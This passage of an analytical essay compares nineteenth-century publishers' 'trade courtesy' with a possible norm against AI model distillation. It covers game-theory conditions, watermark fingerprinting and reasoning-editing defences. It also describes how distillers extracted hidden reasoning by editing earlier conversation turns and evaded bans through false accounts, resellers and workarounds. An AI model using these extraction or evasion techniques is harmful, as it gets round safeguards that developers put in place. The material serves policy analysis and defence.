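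Harper responded to the cheap reprinters by reprinting its own older novels at ten cents each, below cost if necessary. It explained in 1879 that it wanted to leave them no profit to share: "We began to print on ourselves." This had worked against a single firm in 1854, but now new reprinters kept entering the market. In 1886 alone, twenty-six cheap libraries issued more than 1,500 volumes, many of them foreign reprints. Profits and payments to authors dwindled. Appleton had been paying the novelist Rhoda Broughton $1,000 a book, and Holt had been paying Hardy his royalty, until competition from reprints made such payments hard to afford.

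Some of the outsiders later changed sides. Once Lovell had a substantial business to protect, he paid foreign authors and tried to organise the cheap reprinters into a combination that would keep prices steady. Harper, which had built its business on aggressive reprinting, had taken a similar path decades earlier. But these firms became respectable only after they had succeeded, and there was always a younger firm with no such business to protect.

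The Sherman Act of 1890 gave the old houses another reason for caution. It prohibited agreements in restraint of trade, which plainly exposed publishers who had agreed not to compete for authors. Nobody ever challenged courtesy in court, but Spoo thinks the Act helped stop publishers from practicing it openly. The Act probably also discouraged the houses from trying to rebuild the system, which had already collapsed in the 1880s. Literary agents also weakened the rule of association, because their job was to get several publishers bidding.

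By then publishers of all kinds had begun to look to copyright for relief. The Chace Act of 1891 gave foreign authors copyright if the type for their books was set in the United States and they deposited copies no later than the day of publication abroad. Unlike courtesy, the Act bound Munro and Lovell, where it applied, whether or not they cared about Holt's opinion of them.

Many authors couldn't meet the conditions for copyright, but courtesy still gave them some protection. James Joyce had no American copyright in the complete *Ulysses*, but when Random House published it in 1934 with a letter from him authorising the edition, other publishers left it alone for more than thirty years. In 1965 Ace Books sold *The Lord of the Rings* without J.R.R. Tolkien's permission, when its American copyright was in doubt. Tolkien asked readers to buy only the authorised paperback, the press took his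 side, and Ace offered him a royalty. By this time, copyright protected most of what American publishers sold, so leaving a few books alone cost them little.

The success of courtesy in its prime is hard to measure because most of the evidence comes from the letters and memoirs of publishers who belonged to the system, and nobody has counted the violations. Spoo's phrase, "striking though intermittent success", fits the record better than Safner's judgment that courtesy was largely successful between the 1830s and 1891, a period that includes two price wars. The norm usually kept about ten houses from copying one another but did little to restrain the rest of the trade, and it lasted only while the outsiders were too few or too slow to ruin the market.

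### Honour among thieves

The publishers in this system made much of their living by reprinting authors without permission. About 90% of the 234 titles in Harper's first catalogue were English reprints. Holt said that none of the leading publishers would go after a colleague's author "any more than for his watch". The English poet Lionel Johnson used the same comparison against an American who had reprinted one of his essays with compliments. He said that a man whose watch is stolen is not consoled to hear that the thief admires it.

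Holt recognized the inconsistency and called it "honor among thieves". The publishers lessened it by paying authors, but they decided whom to pay and how much, and an author who objected had no remedy. Critics used this against them. Lovell, for example, said he was only following the examples that had made the old houses successful. Harper and Holt still respected each other's claims, because doing so required them to agree only about what publishers owed each other.

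### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

The leading AI developers resemble the courtesy houses in several ways. They are commercial rivals that spend heavily before they can sell anything, and the law gives them little protection against copying. They also face newcomers with little reason to follow their norm. A developer in Beijing that can't buy commercial access to Claude is in much the same position as Lovell in 1879, because the norm would require it to respect established companies' claims and give it very little in return.

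The United States then imported most of its fiction and gained from copying it freely. Spoo told Publishers Weekly that the country became willing to protect foreign works once it was a net exporter of intellectual property. Chinese developers might likewise become more interested in a norm against distillation when they have more to lose from distillation, although so far some release open-weight models and invite others to distil them.

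In other respects the publishers had an easier task. Reprints were sold openly under the author's name, and Holt learned of Harper's plans for Taine from an announcement, before Harper had sold a copy. A distiller has no reason to announce its plans, and its model doesn't carry the name of the model it was distilled from. Publishers could also divide foreign authors among themselves, giving Taine to one house and Dickens to another. AI developers mostly want the same abilities in coding, mathematics and reasoning, so a company that gives up distilling a rival's model has no comparable exclusive claim to receive in exchange.

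Retaliation would also be harder for AI developers. Harper could punish a rival publisher by reprinting Tennyson, but an American developer gains little by distilling a weaker model, and can't hurt a company by copying a model that the company already gives away. The developer also can't easily undercut the price of a model that is free to download, though users still have to pay for the computers to run it.

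Unlike AI developers, who pay to create the model itself, the publishers paid to print and market books that other people had written. British authors could go on writing because they had copyright at home. Reason's *How Writers Coped Without Copyright*, a review of Spoo's book, points out that the episode therefore can't show what would happen if copyright disappeared everywhere. A distiller may compete with AI developers in every market where they hope to recover their costs. If copying became cheap and good enough, it could discourage developers from creating new models, whereas American reprinting never seriously discouraged the writing of English novels. On the other hand, a distilled model takes longer to produce than a reprint, which could fully replace the original novel within days, and it may turn out worse than its teacher.

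Antitrust law would limit AI developers more than it limited the publishers, who did most of their colluding before the Sherman Act existed. The nearest precedent is a 1941 Supreme Court case against the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copied designs. The Court held that the boycott broke the Act, even though copyright did not protect the designs and the Guild was trying to stop what it regarded as piracy. An AI developer can close a distiller's account on its own, but if the leading companies agreed to boycott every business that used a distilled model, their boycott would closely resemble the Guild's.

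## What makes such a norm stable, and do AI developers meet the conditions?

In 1870 Harper left Taine to Holt because Harper had foreign authors of its own and needed Holt to leave them alone. Game theorists describe bargains like this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by cheating once but both lose if both keep cheating. Safner uses this model to explain trade courtesy. It can also show how patient AI developers would have to be, and how good at detecting one another's cheating, for a norm against distillation to hold.

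### Restraint as a repeated game

Imagine two developers that could each distil the other's models. In every round, perhaps one generation of models, each of them either copies or refrains. A developer's payoff is

- *a* if it copies while its rival refrains
- *b* if both refrain
- *c* if both copy
- *d* if it refrains while its rival copies

with *a* > *b* > *c* > *d*. If they play only one round, copying pays better whatever the rival does. Both therefore copy and get *c*, although both would have preferred *b*.

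Repetition can change this. Suppose each developer refrains until the other copies, and then copies in every later round. Developers also care less about later profits than about present ones, so each multiplies the next round's payoff by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, the following round's by δ², and so on. Refraining forever is then worth *b*/(1 − δ). Copying brings *a* once and *c* in every round after that. A developer will refrain if

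$$\frac{b}{1-\delta} \ge a + \frac{\delta c}{1-\delta}$$

which rearranges to

$$\delta \ge \frac{a-b}{a-c}$$

If *a* is 5, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, δ must be at least 0.5, which means a developer must value the next round's profit at least half as much as this round's. These are textbook numbers, and nobody has measured the real payoffs.

This assumes that the rival always finds out. Suppose that it finds out only with probability *p* in each round. Copying once gains the developer *a* − *b*. If the rival notices, the copier loses *b* − *c* in every later round, which is worth δ(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) today. Restraint pays if *p* times that loss is at least as large as the gain, or

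$$\frac{p\,\delta}{1-\delta} \ge \frac{a-b}{b-c}$$

A developer that plans to keep copying until its rival notices faces the same condition. With the same payoffs, the right-hand side is 1. If *p* is 0.2, the developer will refrain only if δ is at least 0.83. A more patient developer, with a δ of 0.9, will refrain even if *p* is only about 0.11.

But the race between developers may not last. One company could pull permanently ahead, or a rival could run out of money, and then nobody would be left to retaliate. If each round carries a 30% chance of this, a δ of 0.9 falls to an effective 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the minimum *p*, the share of copiers that developers must catch, rises from about 0.11 to about 0.59.

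Delayed detection makes copying harder to deter. If the rival takes one extra round to find out, *p* must be at least 0.93 to deter even a single act of copying. If it takes two extra rounds, even certain detection isn't enough. A larger reward for copying can also defeat the norm. If *a* were 9 instead of 5, even certain detection would not deter a developer whose effective δ was 0.63.

The game leaves out several things that matter for AI. Its developers are equals, but a developer that is far ahead has nothing to copy from its rival, so it needs another way to retaliate. The game also has no false accusations. If one developer has a 5% chance in each round of wrongly concluding that the other has copied, permanent retaliation will end their restraint after twenty rounds on average, even if neither ever cheats.

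Meeting the condition also makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to copy, both will copy. *The Evolution of Norms* (Bendor and Swistak, 2001) gives an example of two players who would each return cooperation but who each believe the other never cooperates. They keep cheating each other forever because neither does anything that would correct the other's belief. Musk's testimony that AI companies generally distil one another's models suggests how such a belief might form.

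### Why bystanders have to punish

A developer that retaliates only for its own injuries may not sustain a norm for long. Bendor and Swistak show why with three kinds of player. One plays tit for tat, which means it cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. A more tolerant player retaliates only after two offences in a row. A newcomer starts with an offence and then plays tit for tat.

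When the strict player meets the newcomer, it punishes the opening offence, the newcomer retaliates, and they take turns cheating each other from then on. The tolerant player overlooks the offence and cooperates with the newcomer in every later round. The tolerant player therefore does better than the strict one, even though the strict player's willingness to punish protected everyone. If the others imitate whoever did best, they all become tolerant, and nobody is left to punish a more determined cheat.

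Bendor and Swistak prove that in almost any repeated two-player game in which the future matters enough, no strategy that responds only to a player's own treatment can survive every way in which players might learn and adapt. To survive, a strategy must punish players for what they do to others, bystanders who fail to punish those players, and anyone who fails to punish those bystanders.

A simple rule achieves all this. Everyone starts as a friend, and anyone who cheats a friend or cooperates with a foe becomes a foe. A bystander then has a selfish reason to punish, because it would lose its own standing by doing nothing. Fauchart and von Hippel cite a real example from the economist Avner Greif's work on the Maghribi traders, none of whom would hire an agent who had failed in his obligations to any of the others.

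With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and players who care enough about the future, rules of this kind survive if about two-thirds of the players follow them. That figure assumes a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. Five or ten AI companies hardly fit that description, so the figure should not be treated as the share of them that must comply. Bendor and Swistak also accept that strategies without bystander punishment can last in some conditions, such as when people strongly want to conform. Enforcement can break down if few members hear about offences against others, or if they often misjudge what happened, and the researchers suspect that large communities with poor information need formal institutions.

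AI developers are far from meeting this standard. It would have required them to shun xAI after Musk's admission, and then to shun Anthropic for its computing deal with xAI's parent, SpaceX.

### Whalers and close-knit groups

How members of a group are connected determines whether they have the means to punish one another. Ellickson (1989) argues in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* that people in a close-knit group tend to develop norms that make the group as a whole richer. A group is close-knit if its continuing relationships give each member "power and information sufficient to exercise informal social control".

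Ellickson's example is the whaling industry of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Whalers came from several nations and hunted in every ocean, but their captains often knew one another, and a captain who cheated could expect people at home to hear about it. When two ships met at sea, the officers usually visited each other to exchange news, letters and supplies. The ships also used the same few ports, and 149 men from the island of Nantucket had commanded British whaling ships by 1812.

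Whaling crews often disputed who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had killed. Off Greenland, where the British hunted slow right whales, a crew owned a whale as long as a line connected it to their boat. Sperm whales were stronger and often broke the line, so American crews tended to let the ship that harpooned a whale first keep its claim while it stayed in pursuit. Ellickson notes that whalers avoided vaguer rules, such as giving the whale to whoever had a reasonable prospect of catching it, which would have caused endless arguments.

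*The Judicial Invention of Property Norms* (Deal 2011) disputes part of this history. Deal argues that a court misunderstood how whalers behaved in the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, and that legal scholars took its ruling as proof of a single rule, when the whalers there had settled quarrels case by case, using common sense. But Deal also thinks they managed this partly because they were close-knit, so the objection weakens Ellickson's account of the rules more than the argument about which groups can do without courts.

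Norms may break down when people expect their dealings to end soon, and this may have happened in the same sea. All five reported American lawsuits over the ownership of whales at sea began there, and at least four concerned whales caught between 1852 and 1862, when American whaling was going into decline. In two of the cases, both sides came from the same port. Ellickson suggests that some captains saw the end coming and decided they no longer had to follow the norms, but he also offers another explanation, that the usual American rule didn't suit the local whales.

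A close-knit group need not be tiny. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* discusses Ellickson's later study of cattle ranchers in Shasta County, California, who settled disputes over stray animals with little regard to the law. The reviewer complains that Ellickson never gives the size of the community, and guesses that it had 300 to 1,000 people. Ellickson's test is whether power is spread among the members and gossip travels between them.

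A norm that benefits the group can be bad for everyone else. Whalers' rules helped them kill whales efficiently but did nothing to conserve the whale population. Ellickson thinks the lack of conservation may have suited New England whalers, who had reason to take as many whales as possible before crews from other ports arrived.

### Ostrom's eight principles

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that many people share. Ostrom first looked for particular rules that successful communities had in common, but the rules varied too much from place to place. Ostrom, in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, a published version of a Nobel lecture, instead lists eight broader principles that long-lived arrangements tend to follow:

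1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and members' costs are in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. The users, or monitors who answer to them, watch both the resource and one another.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
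7. The government recognises the members' right to make their own rules.
8. If the resource belongs to a larger system, several layers of organisation share the work of governing it.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the list against 91 later studies, which included 77 detailed cases. For every principle, at least twice as many cases supported it as contradicted it, though the evidence was weakest for the eighth. These are correlations, and a community that is already doing well may find it easier to hold meetings and pay monitors.

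Ostrom's experiments give some causal evidence. Eight participants at a time drew on a shared resource that paid best if they all limited their use. Without talking or fines, they overused it. When they could talk face to face, they often agreed on a limit and kept to it, although the agreement wasn't binding. Participants who could pay to fine one another, but could not talk, fined so often that the cost cancelled much of the benefit. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines did best, earning about 90% of the maximum.

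A related experiment took place in Colombian villages that depended on forests. In five villages, people could discuss how much time to spend in an imaginary forest. In five others, the researchers imposed the ideal limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection in each round. People under the imposed limit took more from the forest than people who could discuss it.

Distillation doesn't use up an AI model the way fishing can use up a fishery. But Safner, who applies the eight principles to publishers, treats the profit from foreign books as a resource that a price war could exhaust. AI developers could likewise exhaust the profit from a new model if models distilled from it became cheap and good enough.

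### American companies among themselves

None of these theorists studied AI developers. The judgements below, including those in the table, are inferences from the theories and from the companies' behaviour so far.

| Group | Approximate size | What a shunned member loses | Does each member gain from the others' restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starred French restaurants | 500 in 2005 | Colleagues' information and respect | Yes |
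| Courtesy publishers | Ten houses in the 1870s | Its claims to foreign authors | Yes |
| Whaling ships | More than 900 around 1846 | News, supplies and a good name in port | Yes |
| Leading American AI developers | Five | Computing deals, warnings about distillers and access to rivals' models | Mostly |
| Chinese developers accused of distillation | Eight | Little that American companies still provide | Very little |
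| Small open-weight developers | Unknown, but many | API accounts and other developers' respect | Often not |

*Number of firms.* OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta are few enough to keep track of one another, which should make a norm easier to enforce than it is among chefs. But a developer that breaks with one of its four rivals may lose an important supplier or customer, while a chef who snubs one colleague has hundreds of others to turn to. Each violation would also involve a larger share of the group, since two firms ignoring the norm would make up 40% of the five.

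These companies release new models every few months, compete for the same customers and sometimes supply one another, so a company that copies a rival this year will have to deal with it next year. They are also more evenly matched than most developers, since one may lead in coding and another in mathematics, and the lead can change. Each could therefore expect to be copied as well as to copy, as the game requires.

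AI developers need things from one another, such as computing capacity, warnings about suspicious accounts and access to rival models for testing. Withholding these as punishment can also hurt the company that withholds them. A chef who refuses to share a recipe loses very little, but a developer that gives up a large computing contract may delay its own next model. Withholding warnings about distillers does the punisher less harm, so it may be a more credible penalty.

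*A clear boundary.* The access version of the norm has a fairly clear boundary, because a company either opened accounts under false names or did not, just as a whale was either attached to a line or not. The permission version is closer to the "reasonable prospect" rule that whalers avoided. Developers would have to agree on whether it covers grading, purchased data and later versions of a distilled model. They would also have to decide whether the group includes Nvidia, which has trained models on Chinese open-weight ones.

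*The expected length of the race* is probably the weakest point. Managers who think that the next one or two generations will decide which company wins have little reason to protect their reputations after that. A company that is falling behind has the most to gain from copying and, if it doubts that it will survive, the least to fear from retaliation. The publishers did not have this problem, because nobody expected to win the book trade outright. If AI developers expect to share the market for decades, they are in much the same position as Harper and Holt.

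American companies therefore come close to meeting the conditions for the access version, if they expect the competition to last. They do not meet the conditions for the permission version, because its boundary is too unclear and they have shown no willingness to punish on one another's behalf. The game supports the safeguard version even less. A model without safeguards mainly endangers the public, so rivals lose little by ignoring the violation, and they can hardly retaliate by releasing dangerous models themselves.

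These companies also lack several of Ostrom's conditions, including an agreed scale of penalties and a quick way to settle disputed accusations. The Frontier Model Forum could provide a place to discuss both, but antitrust law limits how far competitors can agree on joint punishments.

### Chinese companies

Groups can share a norm despite distance and different legal systems. British and American whalers respected each other's claims even though their governments were often on poor terms. But they met as equals and traded with each other, and a captain who lost the other side's goodwill was worse off for it.

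Chinese developers have less to lose. They can't buy access to Claude, so closing their accounts only returns them to where they would have been if they had obeyed. Many of them also give their models away, so they lose little if American companies copy them. For both reasons, *b* is barely larger than *c*. If *a* is 5, *b* is 3 and *c* is 2.8, the right-hand side of the condition rises from 1 to 10. A developer with a δ of 0.9 would then copy even if its rivals were certain to find out.

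This also conflicts with Ostrom's principles. Chinese developers had no part in writing the rule, and they face the harshest penalty a supplier can impose before they have done anything wrong. A graduated system would offer some access to companies that behaved well and reduce or withdraw it for those that did not. That would raise *b* and give Chinese developers something to protect. Bendor and Swistak point out that a stable norm need not condemn an offender forever, so past distillers could in principle earn access again. American developers might refuse to offer access for national security reasons, but they would then give up their main way of making the norm attractive.

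Chinese companies could conceivably develop a norm of their own, because they compete in the same market and are subject to the same courts. But those that let anyone distil their models have little exclusive work to protect from one another.

### Small open-weight developers

Many universities and start-ups may be better off if everybody distils than if nobody does. They gain a great deal from distilling stronger models and lose little when others copy models that they already give away. For them, *c* is larger than *b*, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Retaliation in kind would therefore not deter them, however patient they were or however reliably distillation was detected.

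The Llama3-V case suggests that open-weight developers are still close-knit enough to punish one another, at least for failing to credit others' work. The weights were public, so anyone could check the accusation, and researchers who want jobs and collaborators can't easily ignore their peers.

They would see the permission version much as Lovell saw trade courtesy. If a norm needs the support of most of the people it covers, extending this one to these developers would probably make it fail. They have a better reason to accept the access version, since they can usually open an account in their own name and would lose it if they abused it. That reason lasts only as long as the frontier companies keep selling to them. A start-up denied access for honest research would have as little to lose from using a false account as a company in Beijing does.

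## Can distillation be detected or blocked?

A developer that wants other companies to punish a distiller has to persuade them that distillation took place. Chefs can recognise a copied dish in a photograph, but nobody can reliably tell from a model's answers which other model it learned from. Better evidence can come from the developer's account records, statistical traces in the suspected model, or people and documents inside the company that trained it, but outsiders can check only some of this evidence.

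### Account records

The owner of the teacher model sees every request and the account, payment method and IP address used to make it. In traffic it attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026, Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, apparently to spread the work and avoid notice. Such records can reveal a distillation campaign early. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

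The records show that somebody collected outputs, but not what they did with them. A company also has good reasons not to publish its logs, because they contain customers' data and would show distillers how they were detected. Anthropic instead shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. A second developer that has seen the same accounts can confirm part of an accusation, but it usually competes with the accused too. Toner told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese companies. Experts without access to the logs can judge only whether the companies' reports are plausible and consistent with one another.

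Resellers make it harder to tell who sent a request. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about thirty tenants sell access to Claude. Anthropic found that one large reselling network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so a programmer who bought access through such a network could appear in the same records as a distiller.

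### Fingerprints in the student

Other people could check evidence that comes from the student itself. Most methods for telling whether a finished language model was trained on particular texts do little better than chance. A fingerprint makes the task easier, because the teacher's owner plants a pattern in the teacher's outputs and later looks for it in the suspected student. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this.

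A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. The owner uses a secret key and the two preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, so the division changes whenever those tokens do. The owner then makes the teacher more likely to pick green tokens. A student trained on enough of this text becomes slightly more likely to pick them too.

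An older method raises the score of every green token equally, even those that hardly fit the sentence. Xu and colleagues concentrate on the tokens that will teach the student the most. They can't know which student a distiller will use, so a small proxy model stands in for it. If the proxy gives token *t* the probability *q<sub>t</sub>*, and gives all the green tokens together the probability *L*, the adjustment to the token's score is

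$$\Delta_t = \begin{cases} q_t(1-L) & \text{if } t \text{ is green} \\ -q_t L & \text{if } t \text{ is red} \end{cases}$$

In an invented example, the proxy assigns probability 0.5 to "so", 0.4 to "hence" and 0.1 to "thus". If "so" and "thus" are green, *L* is 0.6 and the adjustments are +0.20 for "so", +0.04 for "thus" and −0.24 for "hence". The owner multiplies these adjustments by a strength setting and adds them to the teacher's scores. This raises the score of the likely green word much more than that of the unlikely one, which barely changes.

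To test a suspect, the owner cuts passages of the teacher's text at many points and checks what the suspect would write next. With an open-weight model it can read the probability of a green token directly. With a closed one it has to sample a token at each point and count the green ones. A model that never learned from the fingerprinted text should favour green about half the time. If the average over *n* points is *g*, and *g* is above 0.5, then

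$$\text{p-value} = e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}$$

If a suspect model produces green 52% of the time over 10,000 points, the p-value is about 0.0003. Over 1,000 points, the same rate gives a p-value of 0.45, which is hardly evidence.

The p-value is an upper limit on the chance that a model never exposed to the fingerprint would score as high. An owner that accuses only when the p-value is below 0.01 will accuse at most one such model in a hundred, on average. The probability that an accused developer is innocent also depends on how common distillation is. If the owner tested 500 models and none had learned from the owner's model, it could expect to make up to five accusations, all false.

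Xu and colleagues trained 100 students on fingerprinted solutions to school mathematics problems and 100 on ordinary solutions. In the most realistic version, the owner had only the suspect's outputs, not its training data, and had used a different model as the proxy. The test caught 55% of the fingerprinted students without flagging any of the others, while the older method caught 24%. The researchers took the cut-off from these same trials, so an owner that had to fix one in advance might do somewhat worse.

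The teacher solved 67% of the problems with a fingerprint this strong, compared with about 80% with a weaker one. Few customers would accept that loss, and Xu and colleagues expect owners to fingerprint only the answers they send to suspicious accounts. But then a student may learn from a mixture of marked and unmarked text, and the signal weakens as the marked share falls. The owner also needs good account records to decide whose answers to mark. These experiments used a teacher with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

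Anyone with the key can repeat the test, which works best on open-weight models, and several of the accused Chinese developers release these. Publishing the key would spoil the fingerprint for future use, but the owner could give the key to a neutral laboratory. The owner should do this before testing any model, because the p-value assumes that the key was chosen without reference to the suspect model. An owner that tried thousands of keys would eventually find one that gave a low p-value for a model that wasn't distilled from its own.

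### Leaks and testimony

Evidence from inside the distiller can be the easiest for outsiders to check. Anyone can read what Musk said under oath about xAI, although his answer, "Partly," doesn't show which Grok models learned from which outputs. A lawsuit can uncover more evidence, as the *Thomson Reuters* case did with Ross's training memos. But a developer would first have to sue, and a company in China might ignore an American court's demand for documents. A former employee could also come forward, but other developers can't rely on that for enforcement.

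### False accusations

A low p-value is evidence that a model learned from fingerprinted text, but not that its developer did anything wrong. If customers post fingerprinted answers online, a model trained on web pages may pick up the fingerprint even if its developer never opened an account. A start-up's model could also inherit the fingerprint from an open-weight model that someone else had distilled. Fingerprinting only the answers sent to suspicious accounts reduces this risk, since less fingerprinted text should reach the public web.

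Resemblance between two models' outputs is much weaker evidence of distillation. A model that shares Claude's favourite phrases, or introduces itself as ChatGPT, may have learned to do so from public web pages. DeepSeek gave this explanation for its models' exposure to OpenAI's answers. Even a word-for-word match with a sentence from the teacher proves little. Xu and colleagues point out that models can generate passages they never trained on and fail to reproduce ones they did.

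Developers falsely accused of distillation would also find it hard to clear themselves. A comedian can produce a dated recording of a joke, but an AI developer would have to open its training data, which it probably regards as a trade secret, and then prove that it had left nothing out. An independent auditor could search the data in confidence, but developers have no agreed procedure for such audits. Without one, developers are likely to believe accusations against companies they already distrust, as comedians do with unpopular colleagues.

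### Editing the reasoning

Developers can also try to make their outputs less useful for training. In *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the teacher model solves a problem normally and then rewrites its reasoning trace before the user sees it. A small model first reduces the trace to a list of abstract steps and the links between them, and a simple program merges neighbouring steps. The teacher then turns the result into dense, formal prose that leaves out the intermediate working, and the system attaches the original answer.

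The researchers trained several small student models on the edited traces and compared the results with two earlier defences. Antidistillation sampling changes which tokens the teacher chooses so that its output is harder to learn from, and DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer for the same purpose. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Defence | Teacher | Qwen2.5-1.5B student | Llama-3.2-3B student |
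|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 74.19% | 66.25% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 71.71% | 38.88% | 28.37% |
| DOGe | 91.81% | 72.79% | 61.87% |
| Answer-then-Edit | 90.74% | 11.24% | 19.02% |

Answer-then-Edit can't lower the teacher's accuracy, because it never changes the answers. Processing takes about twice as long. Li and colleagues also had a chatbot rate how natural the traces seemed, and the ratings fell by no more than 6.2%. But a trace can read smoothly and still be useless to someone who wants to check the working, which the method deliberately removes.

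It also suits problems whose answer is a number or a letter. When a customer asks for a program, a student model can still learn a lot from the program itself, even if the reasoning is hidden. The benefit also may not last. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that some defences that look effective immediately after distillation fail once the student receives further training.

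### Anthropic's October results

In October 2026 Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new measures had cut the reasoning traces harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

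许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report, that Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation with its latest large models. Distillers had made such edits to draw out hidden reasoning. Classifiers, programs that sort requests into suspicious and ordinary, now block extraction attempts, and accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

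Distillers can still train on answers and on the summaries that users see, so a 90% fall in extracted reasoning doesn't mean that distillation fell by 90%. By 许's account, Anthropic found that a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%, or 8.6 points lower. How much the second student gained from the summaries depends on how well it could do before training. Anthropic's count also excludes any extraction it fails to notice, so a distiller that has changed its methods may appear to have stopped.

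OpenAI says it acted after discovering a campaign, active since early July, whose operators had manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning. O'Shei reports that in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests measure how well the model resists attacks that OpenAI has thought of, whereas Anthropic's figure estimates what real distillers obtained.

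These defences also affect honest users. Some developers had to rewrite software that edited earlier messages, and people who run automated systems lose a way to notice mistakes. Anthropic says its classifiers' false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. If that is the rate per request, a million legitimate requests could still produce almost a thousand mistaken blocks. Since late September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests. It has also tightened identity checks on accounts in educational, security research and start-up programmes, because distillers often used those programmes to set up false accounts. Students and small companies may find it harder than large businesses to prove who they are.

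These defenses don't stop companies from buying transcripts of other people's conversations with a model. The transcripts that SenseTime bought came from ordinary users of Claude, who would have passed an identity check. A classifier that looks for extraction would have found nothing in their conversations. Hiding the model's reasoning makes such transcripts less valuable, but they still contain its answers. Developers can forbid companies that build on their models from selling users' conversations, but this again relies on a contract.

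### Do barriers replace the norm?

Barriers can't replace the norm. They have little effect on a company that buys transcripts or trains on ordinary answers, and they don't stop a company from releasing a distilled model without safeguards. But they do make violations of the access version of the norm easier to judge. A company that repeatedly used false names to get around a block would find it hard to argue that its model had picked up Claude's style from the web.

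Chefs' partial secrecy also supports their norm by giving them information to withhold from colleagues who misbehave. AI developers could similarly reward customers with a good record by showing them reasoning traces. They currently hide full traces from most customers, so customers gain nothing extra by following the rules.

The barriers may themselves depend on a norm among developers to build them. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning distillers away, and acknowledged that doing nothing would have been easier. Anthropic also urged other developers and the platforms that host models to build similar defences, because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model. A student model distilled from that one would still compete with Claude, and Anthropic cannot use a filter or contract to make a rival refuse a paying customer.

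## Can loss of reputation deter a distiller?

A bad reputation harms a company only if other people act on it. Rivals can close a distiller's accounts, and customers can buy elsewhere. Researchers can decline to work for it, investors can decline to fund it, and cloud providers can stop hosting its models. Governments can restrict what it buys. The clearest penalty so far came from a rival. OpenAI stopped supplying a company that xAI's parent had bought, which seems to have done little damage.

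### Rivals

In January 2026, three months before Musk testified, Anthropic cut xAI's developers off from Claude, which they had been using through Cursor, a code editor that offers several companies' models. VentureBeat reports that Tony Wu, a co-founder of xAI, told staff that Cursor had described the ban as a new policy towards all of Anthropic's major competitors. On that account, Anthropic was refusing to help a competitor rather than punishing a distiller. Wu expected "a hit on productivity", according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*, but thought the ban would push xAI to develop its own coding models. If it did, another ban would hurt xAI less.

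The ban may not have worked. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) describes allegations that xAI kept training its Grok model on Claude's outputs, possibly through personal accounts and a coding assistant called Blackbox AI. If this is true, an American frontier developer has broken both the access and permission versions of the norm.

Anthropic did business with xAI's parent, SpaceX, despite Musk's testimony and the earlier ban. In early May, about a week after the testimony, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 300 megawatts. Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic" in February but now said he was impressed by its leaders. A market researcher quoted in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) thought a shared rivalry with OpenAI explained the deal.

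OpenAI, whose models xAI had distilled, announced in August that it would stop supplying Cursor. SpaceX had just bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion in stock, and OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, "based on our experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". It noted that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI proposed to end the service on 12 November and refused to supply any new models in the meantime, including Astra.

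So an admission of distillation did contribute to a company losing a supplier. But OpenAI was the injured party, and it was withdrawing from a product that now belonged to a competitor. Its contract also gave it only a short period to cancel after the change of owner. Cursor did not lose much, and Musk said he could not care less. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's traffic, by its chief executive's estimate, and that developers could still use them there by paying OpenAI directly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, adds that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had produced jointly with Musk's AI business.

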